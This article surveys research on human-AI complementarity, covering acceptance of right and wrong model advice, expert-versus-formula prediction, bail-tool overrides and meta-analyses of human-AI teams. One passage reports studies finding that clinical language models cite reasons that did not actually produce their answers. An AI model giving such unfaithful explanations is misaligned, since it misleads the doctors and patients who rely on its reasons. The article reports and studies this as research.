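# Human-AI complementarity when the user cannot follow the model's reasoning

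## The decision-maker, the model and what counts as a gain

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person using an AI system makes better decisions than either the person or the system would make alone. Researchers in medicine, economics, computer science and philosophy study it because many institutions give a person a model's recommendation but leave that person in charge of the decision. The arrangement becomes harder to judge when the model is often more accurate than the person and the person cannot follow its reasoning. The user then has to decide how far to rely on an answer without being able to assess the reasons for it.

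Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a late 2025 experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patient cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked unaided. Another saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, by then an old language model, with no explanation or a very brief one that might only paraphrase the case. This second group scored 5.0 percentage points higher than the first, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). GPT-4 got 15 of the 20 cases right in this format, a higher score than any group of radiologists achieved. The advice may have helped the radiologists a little, but they would have scored higher by always copying it.

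### Why the user cannot follow

A recommendation is opaque when the user cannot see its reasons, cannot understand them or cannot trust that they are the real ones. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given moment if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The same model can be opaque to a patient and fairly clear to the engineer who built it.

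Sometimes the user receives no reasons. Müller's example is a bank that rejects a credit card application and tells the applicant only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. He calls this shallow opacity, because whoever controls the system could end it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists such secrecy as one source of opacity, alongside technical illiteracy and the characteristics and scale of machine learning.

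In other cases the model's full reasoning is available, but the user cannot understand it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November is a more extreme case. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Mathematicians can therefore be confident of a result whose proof none of them can read. Doctors seldom have such a checker,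 and inspecting the model would not help them much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that a doctor who inspected a diagnostic network would often find millions of numerical parameters. Müller also distinguishes systems that experts do not understand from systems that no expert could ever understand. The distinction makes little difference to a doctor with a patient waiting, but it matters to anyone hoping that better training of doctors or better tools will remove the problem.

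Users have the most trouble noticing that they cannot follow a model's reasoning when it gives clear, readable reasons that did not produce its answer. A match between the stated reasons and the actual ones is usually called *faithfulness*. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical models by removing the medical terms they had cited and checking whether the answer depended on them. The answer depended on cited symptoms only 19.2% of the time and on cited anatomical terms 31.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of term. In one case, a model correctly relied on heart anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, but it also cited the mother's substance use, which did not affect its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in closed-source language models on medical questions. Physicians in that study saw differences in quality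 between the models' explanations, but lay readers rated them all about equally good.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on those experts anyway. This is a fair defence of using such explanations for some purposes, but it does not help a doctor who wants to test a particular answer. If she refutes a reason that played no part in producing the diagnosis, she learns little about whether the diagnosis is wrong.

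### Following all of the advice, or some of it

Full adoption means that the user carries out the model's recommendation in every case, or at every step. An override is a decision against the recommendation. Partial adoption is anything between full adoption and ignoring the model, and it includes practices that work quite differently.

A doctor may take the model's diagnosis for one patient and keep her own for the next. Every final diagnosis then comes from either her or the model, so the best she can do is pick the right one whenever either is right.

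With numerical estimates, a user can also average within a single case. Suppose a buyer values a house at $300,000, a model says $360,000, and the buyer settles on $330,000. Her estimate has moved half the distance to the advice, so her *weight on advice* is 0.5. If the house is worth $335,000, her final figure is more accurate than either original estimate. If it is worth $400,000, both original estimates were too low, and her final figure is less accurate than the model's. A user choosing among several options may likewise, after an exchange with the model, pick one that neither had first proposed, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

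A user can also adopt a plan partially, following the model's advice at some steps and not others. A chess player might accept an engine's advice to sacrifice a piece and then choose the next moves herself, but the sacrifice was good only because of a continuation that she may not find. The value of accepting one piece of advice therefore depends on what she does with the later advice. A user's *adherence level* is the probability that she follows the recommendation at a given step.

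### One hundred yes-or-no cases

The arithmetic is simplest when each case is separate from the others. Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the model's answers and may change her own.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

The person alone scores 70 and the model alone scores 85. Someone who always chose correctly between their two answers would score 95. Choosing between the answers can't gain the remaining 5 points, because the person and the model gave the same wrong answer on those questions.

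Assume that the person keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. Real users mostly do. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical data sets, and in five of them clinicians abandoned an answer they shared with the model in about 2% of such cases or fewer, though in a small X-ray study the figure was 14%. On this assumption only the 35 disagreements matter. Let h be the acceptance rate for right advice: the share of the 25 cases with a wrong first answer and a right model in which she switches. Let f be the acceptance rate for wrong advice, the share of the 10 opposite cases in which she switches and so loses a correct answer. The pair then scores

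60 + 10(1 − f) + 25h.

These rates also go by other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses definitions from Schemmer and colleagues, in which h is "relative AI reliance" and 1 − f is "relative self-reliance". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for the loss that f measures, where a user gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Some published rates measure something different. Spitzer and colleagues, for instance, counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. In the group without proper explanations, the diagnoses matched in 81% to 90% of cases when the model was right and 25% to 31% when it was wrong, but these figures include radiologists who would have given the same diagnosis unaided.

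Suppose a user accepts 50% of the model's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. She scores 60 + 7 + 12.5 = 79.5. This is augmentation, because she does better with the model than without it. It falls short of complementarity, because the model alone scores 85. If she accepts 90% of the right advice and still 30% of the wrong, she scores 60 + 7 + 22.5 = 89.5, which is higher than either she or the model scores alone.

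Her overrides account for the difference. With h = 0.5 she makes 7 correct overrides and 12.5 wrong ones, so she ends 5.5 points below full adoption. With h = 0.9 she makes the same 7 correct overrides but only 2.5 wrong ones. Complementarity here requires more correct overrides than wrong ones, or 10(1 − f) > 25(1 − h). Campagner and colleagues prove more generally that when the model is more accurate than the user, and the user keeps the answers they agree on, the pair beats both of them exactly when the user's overrides are right more often than wrong.

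Suppose that she cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts it at random with probability q. Both rates then equal q, and her average score is 60 + 10(1 − q) + 25q = 70 + 15q. The score rises with q because the model is right in 25 of the disagreements and she is right in 10. It goes from 70 when she ignores the model to 85 when she always follows it, so on average she never does worse than she would alone or better than the model. If the model were less accurate than she is, her score would fall as q rose.

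In this example, ignorance alone is therefore not enough to cause impairment, where the person does worse with the model than without it. She must lose more correct answers than she gains, which happens when f is more than 2.5 times h. A user who accepts 20% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice scores 69. This could happen, for example, if the model's mistakes matched popular misconceptions while its correct answers looked strange.

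*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes how often a person follows the model from how well the person tells situations apart. A raw score combines the two, and the random case helps to separate them. The user who scored 79.5 accepted the model's answer in 15.5 of 35 disagreements. Accepting at random equally often would have given her about 76.6, so roughly 6.6 points of her gain came from following a better adviser and 2.9 from choosing when to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed the model more often under one version of the interface than under another, with no detectable improvement in telling right advice from wrong. The model was right in 75% of trials. The share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

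Many researchers would rather see the second dimension improve. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which excludes blanket compliance with an accurate system. But in the example, a user with no discrimination who adopts all the advice scores 85, while the user with some discrimination scores 79.5. Ranking users by appropriate reliance can therefore produce the opposite order from ranking them by correct decisions.

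### The choice of yardstick

| How the user treats disagreements | h | f | Score | Against person alone | Against model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts mostly the wrong advice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69 | −1 | −16 |
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | −15 |
| Accepts half at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| Somewhat selective | 0.5 | 0.3 | 79.5 | +9.5 | −5.5 |
| Full adoption | 1 | 1 | 85 | +15 | 0 |
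| Selective, accepts most right advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 89.5 | +19.5 | +4.5 |
| Perfect selection | 1 | 0 | 95 | +25 | +10 |

A score of 79.5 is a clear success for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the model, but a failure for an agency that could run the model unattended and wants to know whether a human reviewer improves the results. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, express the two standards as differences: the pair's performance minus the person's, and the pair's performance minus that of the better party, whether person or model. A positive result on the first does not determine the sign of the second, and on average experiments have found that the pair outperforms the person but not the better party.

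*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Access to the model therefore added little to what physicians achieved unaided, and the assisted physicians missed most of the improvement that the model achieved alone.

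Either the human or the model may be more accurate alone. In a heartbeat-reading study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians alone were right 59% of the time, a simulated model 70% and the clinicians with its advice 66%, which is augmentation but not complementarity. In a study of endoscopists who diagnosed lesions of the colon and rectum from video, the doctors alone reached 77%, the model 73% and the doctors with the model 80%. That pair achieved complementarity by 3 points, the gain over the doctors alone, but a comparison with only the model would show a gain of 7 points.

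*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains that averages over people can also mislead. For example, two managers might score 90 and 50 alone, and a model 80. If the stronger manager ignores the model and the weaker one copies it, they score 90 and 80. Their average is then 85, above both the model's 80 and their unaided average of 70, but neither manager has scored higher than the better of their own unaided score and the model's.

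Even with the right baseline, complementarity is a limited measure. Ferrario and colleagues observe that in its standard form it is a yes-or-no property that ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent on it. It is also relative to how well the person and the model do alone, so a person who scores 30 and a model that scores 35 achieve it by scoring 40 together. And nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model may have a record of past cases, from which she could learn that the model is right in 25 of every 35 such disagreements. But when she has to decide, she cannot tell whether her case is one of those 25 or one of the other 10, a difficulty that Hatherley and colleagues discuss as the reconciliation problem.

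## Experts compared with formulas and algorithms

For more than seventy years, psychologists have compared experts judging alone with formulas applied to the same facts, and the experts have seldom done better. Later studies looked at courts, shops and personnel offices, where people see a rule's recommendation and may reject it. When the correct answers eventually become known, researchers can check whether people's overrides are right more often than wrong.

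### What makes a comparison fair

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. Despite the name, people outside clinics use this method too, including parole boards and admissions tutors. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the facts into a prediction.

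A fair test compares an expert and a formula on the same cases, with the same information, and scores both against an outcome that becomes known later. The cases must be new to the formula, because an equation fitted to 200 patients will look more accurate on those 200 than on the next 200. If the task is a yes-or-no decision, the share of yes decisions should also be the same for both. If a bail judge releases 95% of defendants and a formula releases 70%, more of the defendants she releases may miss court, even if she is better at judging risk.

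Giving the expert and the model the same information isolates skill at combining facts, but it removes any advantage the expert has from knowing more. A model can therefore be better at reading a given file and still be worse at the job. The radiologists in the late 2025 experiment, for example, saw only what GPT-4 saw, whereas a radiologist in a hospital might look up older scans or telephone the doctor who ordered the new one.

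### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 early comparisons of expert and statistical predictions in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. They covered questions such as which students would get good grades and which parolees would reoffend. The experts did not clearly do better than the statistical methods in any of them.

By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published their review *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* in *Science*, nearly 100 studies had compared experts' judgments with formulas. One of their examples was a test by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 judges tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only the results of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with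 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best.

In another example, doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then invariably fatal, and rated each on nine characteristics and on overall severity. A formula that combined the nine ratings predicted how long the patients would live, but the doctors' overall ratings did not. The doctors had noticed the relevant signs but could not weigh them as well as an equation could.

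These formulas were easy to follow. A clinician could work out Goldberg's rule on paper in a few seconds, so a failure to understand the formulas cannot explain the experts' poorer results.

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many such exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. In the example of the hundred cases, a person using a model more accurate than they are does worse than the model alone under the same condition.

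William Grove and colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000 as *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, which statistically pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. By one count, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. Under other scoring methods, the formulas clearly won in as few as 33% of studies and the experts in as many as 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Greater experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the file included an interview, the kind of evidence they might expect to read best.

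The formulas' average lead of 10%, with ties in nearly half the studies, is modest. Some experts still outperform the formula in modern comparisons, as the endoscopists did in Campagner and colleagues' data. The older literature gives reason to expect a formula to do at least as well as an expert when both have the same information, but it can't show what happens when the expert has information that the formula lacks.

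### Outcomes that nobody sees

Much of the newer evidence comes from institutional records, which have a *selective labels* problem: the expert's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have come back to court, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Judges' decisions to jail some defendants make it hard to score an algorithm that would have released them. A jailed man's record shows no misconduct, but only because he was in jail. Leaving jailed defendants out of the test does not help much, because judges may release some defendants for reasons missing from the file, such as a relative who promises to bring them to court. Released defendants with bad files would then be safer than jailed defendants with equally bad files, and an algorithm tested only on the released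 would get a misleading score.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this in a study of bail by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The behaviour of all 90 after release is on record, so the algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of them to hypothetically jail. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judge.

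In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell as well, and the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume that courts fully adopt the algorithm's decisions. If a judge receives the ranking and can override it, how much of the gain remains depends on her overrides.

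Selective labels can also keep users from learning how accurate a machine is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees whether the machine was right only when she acts, for instance by ordering a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker can fail to learn the machine's accuracy, and she may keep overruling it some of the time forever. A user with long experience of a tool may therefore still not know when to trust it.

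### What happens when people override

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), an early large study, followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants, from best to worst, as green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. A manager made an exception by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without an offer. Introducing the test increased the time that new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

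This compares managers with each other, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. But if managers had mostly been acting on good private knowledge, those who used their discretion most should have ended up with better workers. The firms seem to have had augmentation without complementarity, because managers hired better with the test than they had without it but would have hired better still by following it more closely.

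The most detailed evidence is also about bail, but from judges who had a tool to consult. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool was simple even for its time. It gave points for factors such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges, converted these into risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommended jail for defendants with the top score for new criminal activity. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

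Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who ranks defendants as the tool does but is more lenient than its designers performs equally well. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. To estimate the misconduct rate if all defendants below a given risk score were released, they plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

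At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than a lottery would have, although this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The tool was only a little better than choosing at random whom to release. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% if the court released everyone and 13.8% if it released only those the tool recommended releasing. Among the defendants the judges did release, it was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate of misconduct but not the number of incidents. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were rearrested. The number would have been nearly 15 if all 100 had been released, and about 12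 if 83 had been chosen at random.

So overrides do harm if the person's reasons for departing from the advice are worse than the advice, even when the adviser is not very good.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, and those who were more accurate than it also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. This minority was still part of the main result when Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. How often a judge overrode the tool was not significantly related to her performance. Years on the bench, a law degree and experience as a prosecutor made no detectable difference either, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Differences in skill persisted over time. A judge whose misconduct rate was predicted from the first half of her cases to be 1 point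 above the tool's was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half.

A court would find it hard to let only its best judges override the tool, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify the best ones. The study's "high-skill" group consists of judges with more than a 10% chance of doing better than the tool, so it probably includes some who do not.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants did so 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were growing but lowered it for products in decline. This is probably because the tool had little sales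 history for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge of the trade was more useful there.

A retailer with those results could let merchants decide on new and growing product lines and leave the old ones to the tool. That would be better than allowing or forbidding all overrides. Unlike the court, the retailer would not have to work out which merchants are good at overriding, because it can see which stage a product has reached.

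The bail and retail studies measure the losses from overriding a tool compared with fully adopting it. Neither shows that judges or merchants would have decided better without a tool, so the losses are failures of complementarity, not evidence that the tools impaired their decisions.

Whether people outperform a rule also depends on how good the rule is. At one lender, sales staff who could negotiate loan prices earned about 9% to 11% more profit than the firm's list prices would have earned. But according to Columbia Business School's account of the study, prices optimised for each market, using the same information as the list, could have raised profits by up to 27% over what the staff achieved. The 27% figure is a calculation, and customers might have reacted differently if the lender had actually charged those prices.

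### Private information and other aims

Experts who override a model may have information that the model lacks, or they may want something that the researchers did not measure. Either would make a good decision look like an error.

In some jobs, people clearly have information that the algorithm lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without taking into account that some goods fold or compress, and workers packed some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. They also cite an inventory study in which store managers' discretion may have been profitable because they had better information. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation, reports that a model usually set more profitable prices than salespeople did, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.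 A model has few past examples of such cases to learn from, as with the growing product lines at the parts retailer.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. Among the studies that Angelova and colleagues review, one finds that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have no measurable justification, and that many doctors choose no better than at random. Another finds that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. A third finds that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

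Angelova and colleagues also tested the defence directly. They built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the same facts the tool used. Its predictions reflect a judge's general habits but not whatever else influenced her in a particular case. If those other influences are useful knowledge, she should make better decisions than the algorithm that imitates her. The better judges did, but the others did worse, which means that the additional considerations they brought to their cases made their decisions worse.

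Both groups of judges had private information, but only the better judges were good at telling which parts of it mattered. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had flagged. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they also put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

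The judges in this court had less opportunity to use private information than experts in many workplaces would. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which the defendant attended by video link and which usually lasted under five minutes. A doctor who has examined a patient, or a manager who has interviewed an applicant, has more information that the algorithm lacks, but the old finding about interviews suggests they may not use it well.

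The second defence, that people pursue other aims, is weaker for bail than for most decisions, because the law in that city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and reached similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool, but concern for fairness cannot explain the poor results, since the more accurate judges were generally the fairer ones.

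Hoffman and colleagues considered whether hiring managers were accepting shorter service from workers who were better in other ways, and judged this unlikely to explain their results. In other settings, people's other aims clearly matter, though employers would not always share them. The Alibaba workers, for example, sometimes chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended, possibly because these took less effort to pack.

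A judge may also care about how a decision will look. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing what judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person reoffends. If so, some apparent trust in a tool is self-protection, and how often people follow its advice is a poor guide to whether they think it is right.

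The two defences explain some overrides well, but not the average one. Helpful overrides occur mostly in cases with little history, where a user knows a specific, relevant fact, or among a few people who are good at recognising such facts.

The tools in these studies are mostly old and simple. Current models can extract much more from images and text, but the improvement may be small when the input is a short list of facts. The city's point score predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning method of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues had used. When a file contains so few facts, a much better prediction would have to use facts from outside it, some of which only the judge has.

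## Results when people decide with a model's help

Records from courts and shops show how people's overrides turned out but seldom show how the same people would have decided without a tool. Researchers can test this by giving similar cases to people working alone, to the model working alone and to people who see the model's advice, then scoring all three against known answers.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 met the criteria for inclusion, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons. On average, people performed better with AI than alone, but the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

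### The average over 106 experiments

The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. Suppose people score 70% alone and 76% with a model, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The gain over people alone is then g = 0.6. If the model alone scores 78%, it is the better of the two parties, and comparing the pair with it gives g = −0.2.

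The real averages were close to these invented ones. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. They did slightly worse than the better of the person and the model working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The first figure is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if the model had helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better party, and the loss remained when they removed outlying results or any single experiment.

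Still, the average is of little use for predicting how a particular pair will perform. Almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) came from real differences between the experiments, not chance. The baseline is also strict, because Vaccaro and colleagues identified whether the people or the model did better after seeing the scores. A hospital that has to choose between its doctors and a model beforehand may choose the worse one, and using both gives some protection against that mistake. Many of the experiments also scored only overall accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad. People might be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

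The pairs' results differed between decision and creation tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, the pairs did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48), but this gain was based on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically significant.

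Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the model. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the model each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance. The average result of those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

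### Who was better alone

How well people did with the model's help depended most on whether they or the model were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, people working with the model did better than either alone (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the model was more accurate, they did worse together than the model did alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37).

Stronger models apparently helped people more than weaker ones did, compared with people working alone. When the model was better than people, the gain over people alone was 0.74. When people were better, it was 0.46, which is also the gain over the better party. However, people using the stronger models still did worse than those models did alone.

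Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest, as a further explanation, that people who are good at a task may be better at judging when to trust a model. They illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, both of which used the same interface and a model that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the model when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the model when identifying birds.

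The bird result requires some skill at choosing when to follow the model, because someone who followed it at random would have scored between 73% and 81%, however often they followed it. The review result does not require this skill, since a person who followed the model in a random 78% of cases would also have scored 69%. Participants in that task may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the score alone is not evidence of it.

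Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical data sets show the same split and also record how clinicians responded to the model's advice. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. The last two columns below show the acceptance rates h and f used in the hundred-case example, calculated here from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians with model | Right advice accepted (h) | Wrong advice accepted (f) |
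|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in the colon | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

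The pair achieved complementarity in the last three tasks, the only ones in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the model. In the other four, the pair's accuracy was between the clinicians' and the model's.

Campagner and colleagues call the failure in those four tasks a "dominance trap". They suggest that users can become too reliant on a model with a strong advantage and stop correcting its errors. Their counts do not fit this explanation well. Clinicians rejected about 85% or more of the wrong advice, so they were still correcting the model, but they accepted only 16% to 41% of the right advice. On the knee scans, they overrode the model 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases, so they would have done better by relying on it more.

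Clinicians accepted correct advice at the highest rates in the studies on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, the only two of the seven that used a real AI system rather than a simulated one. Clinicians may recognise good advice more easily when the system's successes and errors follow some pattern, but two studies are too few to establish this.

To beat a model that is more accurate than they are, users must make more right overrides than wrong ones. Similarly, for users who are more accurate than the model to beat their own unaided accuracy, their switches to its answer must be right more often than wrong.

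Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version, for users who sometimes abandon an answer they share with the model. The net loss from these changes is the number of right shared answers that users abandon minus the number of wrong ones they correct. The pair beats the model if right overrides outnumber wrong overrides by more than this net loss, and beats the person if right switches outnumber wrong switches by more than the same amount.

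In the X-ray study, the clinicians abandoned 16 right answers that they and the model had shared and corrected 10 shared wrong ones, a net loss of 6. But they were right in 45 overrides of the model and wrong in 9, and right in 38 switches to its answer and wrong in 5. Over 288 readings, they therefore finished with 30 more right answers than the model and 27 more than they had unaided. This arithmetic is exact for every human-model pair that succeeds, but a hospital can't learn from it how to produce one.

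### Chances to learn

People may choose badly between their own answer and the model's because nobody has told them how often each is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis to see what participants had been able to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 studies included a condition with feedback.

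Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the model, the average result was g = −0.17 in conditions without feedback and 0.12 with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger in experiments where the model explained its answers, with results of −0.31 without feedback (−0.48 to −0.11) and 0.30 with it (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

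This is suggestive, but the best result rests on only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time. They also examined three studies with records of each case, in which participants gradually learned to follow a better model more closely, but only if the cases gave them an informative signal about when to do so.

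Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and models could achieve together. That may be right for jobs where people soon learn the correct answer. In many other jobs, they learn it late or never. A bail judge, for example, cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The experiments without feedback may be more realistic for those jobs.

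### Doctors with GPT-4

The meta-analysis covers publications up to June 2023, too early for most trials of chatbots. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

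GPT-4's 92% is a score based on points, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Graders gave points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician who knew the answer but wrote little could therefore score lower than a model that wrote out everything.

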